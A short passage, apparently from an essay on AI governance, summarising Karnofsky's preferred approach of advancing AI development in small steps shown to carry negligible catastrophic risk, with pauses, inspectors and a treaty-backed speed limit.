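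Karnofsky's preferred approach would reduce both dangers. Developers would take a small step forward once they could show that it carried negligible catastrophic risk, then stop again. Researchers would get stronger models to study without anyone having to prove first that superintelligence was safe, and regulators could halt development after a bad surprise. He thought this might take decades. A short treaty could cover the first stop and perhaps the first step, but governments would need the inspectors and the speed limit in place before that step began.
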